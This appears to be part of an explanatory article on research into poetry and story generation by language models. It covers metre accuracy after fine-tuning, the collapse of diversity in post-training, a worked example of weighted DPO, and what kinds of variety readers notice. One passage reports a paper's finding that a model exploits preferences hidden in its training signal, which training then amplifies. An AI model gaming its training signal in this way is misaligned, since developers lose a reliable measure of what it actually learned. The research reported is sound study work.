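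An Arabic model learned metre from imitation alone. *Shaer* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on classical poems from a collection of 116,032, each labelled with its metre and length. The share of the model's poems in the requested metre rose from 26% to 95%, and the share with exactly the right number of half-lines rose from 44% to 83%. An automated check found no exact copies of training poems among 3,481 test outputs.

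Human readers found the poems' literary quality competitive with other systems' work, but they saw only five top-ranked poems from each system. Still, the metre results suggest a model that usually breaks a form may need more correct examples, not a new kind of reward. Developers could test this in English by fine-tuning a model on thousands of limericks with labelled metre.

### The same emotional arc in different words

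The most serious objection to the variety methods is that they may work only on the kinds of variety they measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines two other features of stories, their emotional arc and their type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even when researchers trained the model with techniques designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the model exploits preferences hidden in the training signal and training keeps amplifying them.

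The weighted DPO formula shows how this could happen. Suppose readers choose stories that open with dialogue over stories that open with description 60% of the time. If both kinds have the same average deviation, the weights leave this preference at 60%. With β at 0.1, a model that began with an even split and was trained to the exact optimum would open 98% of its stories with dialogue. Its stories could still score well for diversity because their characters and settings differ.

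A developer could add openings and emotional arcs to the measure of deviation. That would reduce sameness in both, but the model could still overuse one kind of ending or narrator. Researchers have to think of a pattern before they can measure it, so a high diversity score never rules out sameness in features it doesn't cover.

### Which variety would readers notice?

Readers may not notice every increase in variety that a program detects. When judges in the study by Chung and colleagues compared weighted DPO with GPT-4o, their agreement about which set was more diverse was 0.95, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When they compared weighted DPO with ordinary DPO, agreement was only 0.12. They preferred the weighted set overall, but the difference was evidently hard to see. The judges read summaries, so they could compare plots but not prose.

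Measures can also give conflicting results for the same stories. The stories that Karouzos and colleagues tested became more similar in meaning but not in wording. A third measure, which checks whether statements in one text contradict or follow from those in another, indicated that the stories still described logically distinct events. For example, two stories about lonely lighthouse keepers could fit all three results if one keeper leaves the island and the other stays, though a reader might still call them the same story.

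What people notice probably depends on how many texts they read and why. Someone who asks for one birthday poem will mainly notice whether it rhymes as requested. Someone who asks for five story ideas will compare the premises and may not care that every sentence has the same rhythm. A teacher or magazine editor who reads hundreds of submissions is more likely to recognise recurring openings, emotional arcs and names. Researchers could test this by giving readers sets of stories that differ in only one of these respects and asking how alike the stories seem. Without such a test, developers don't know which diversity score to optimise.
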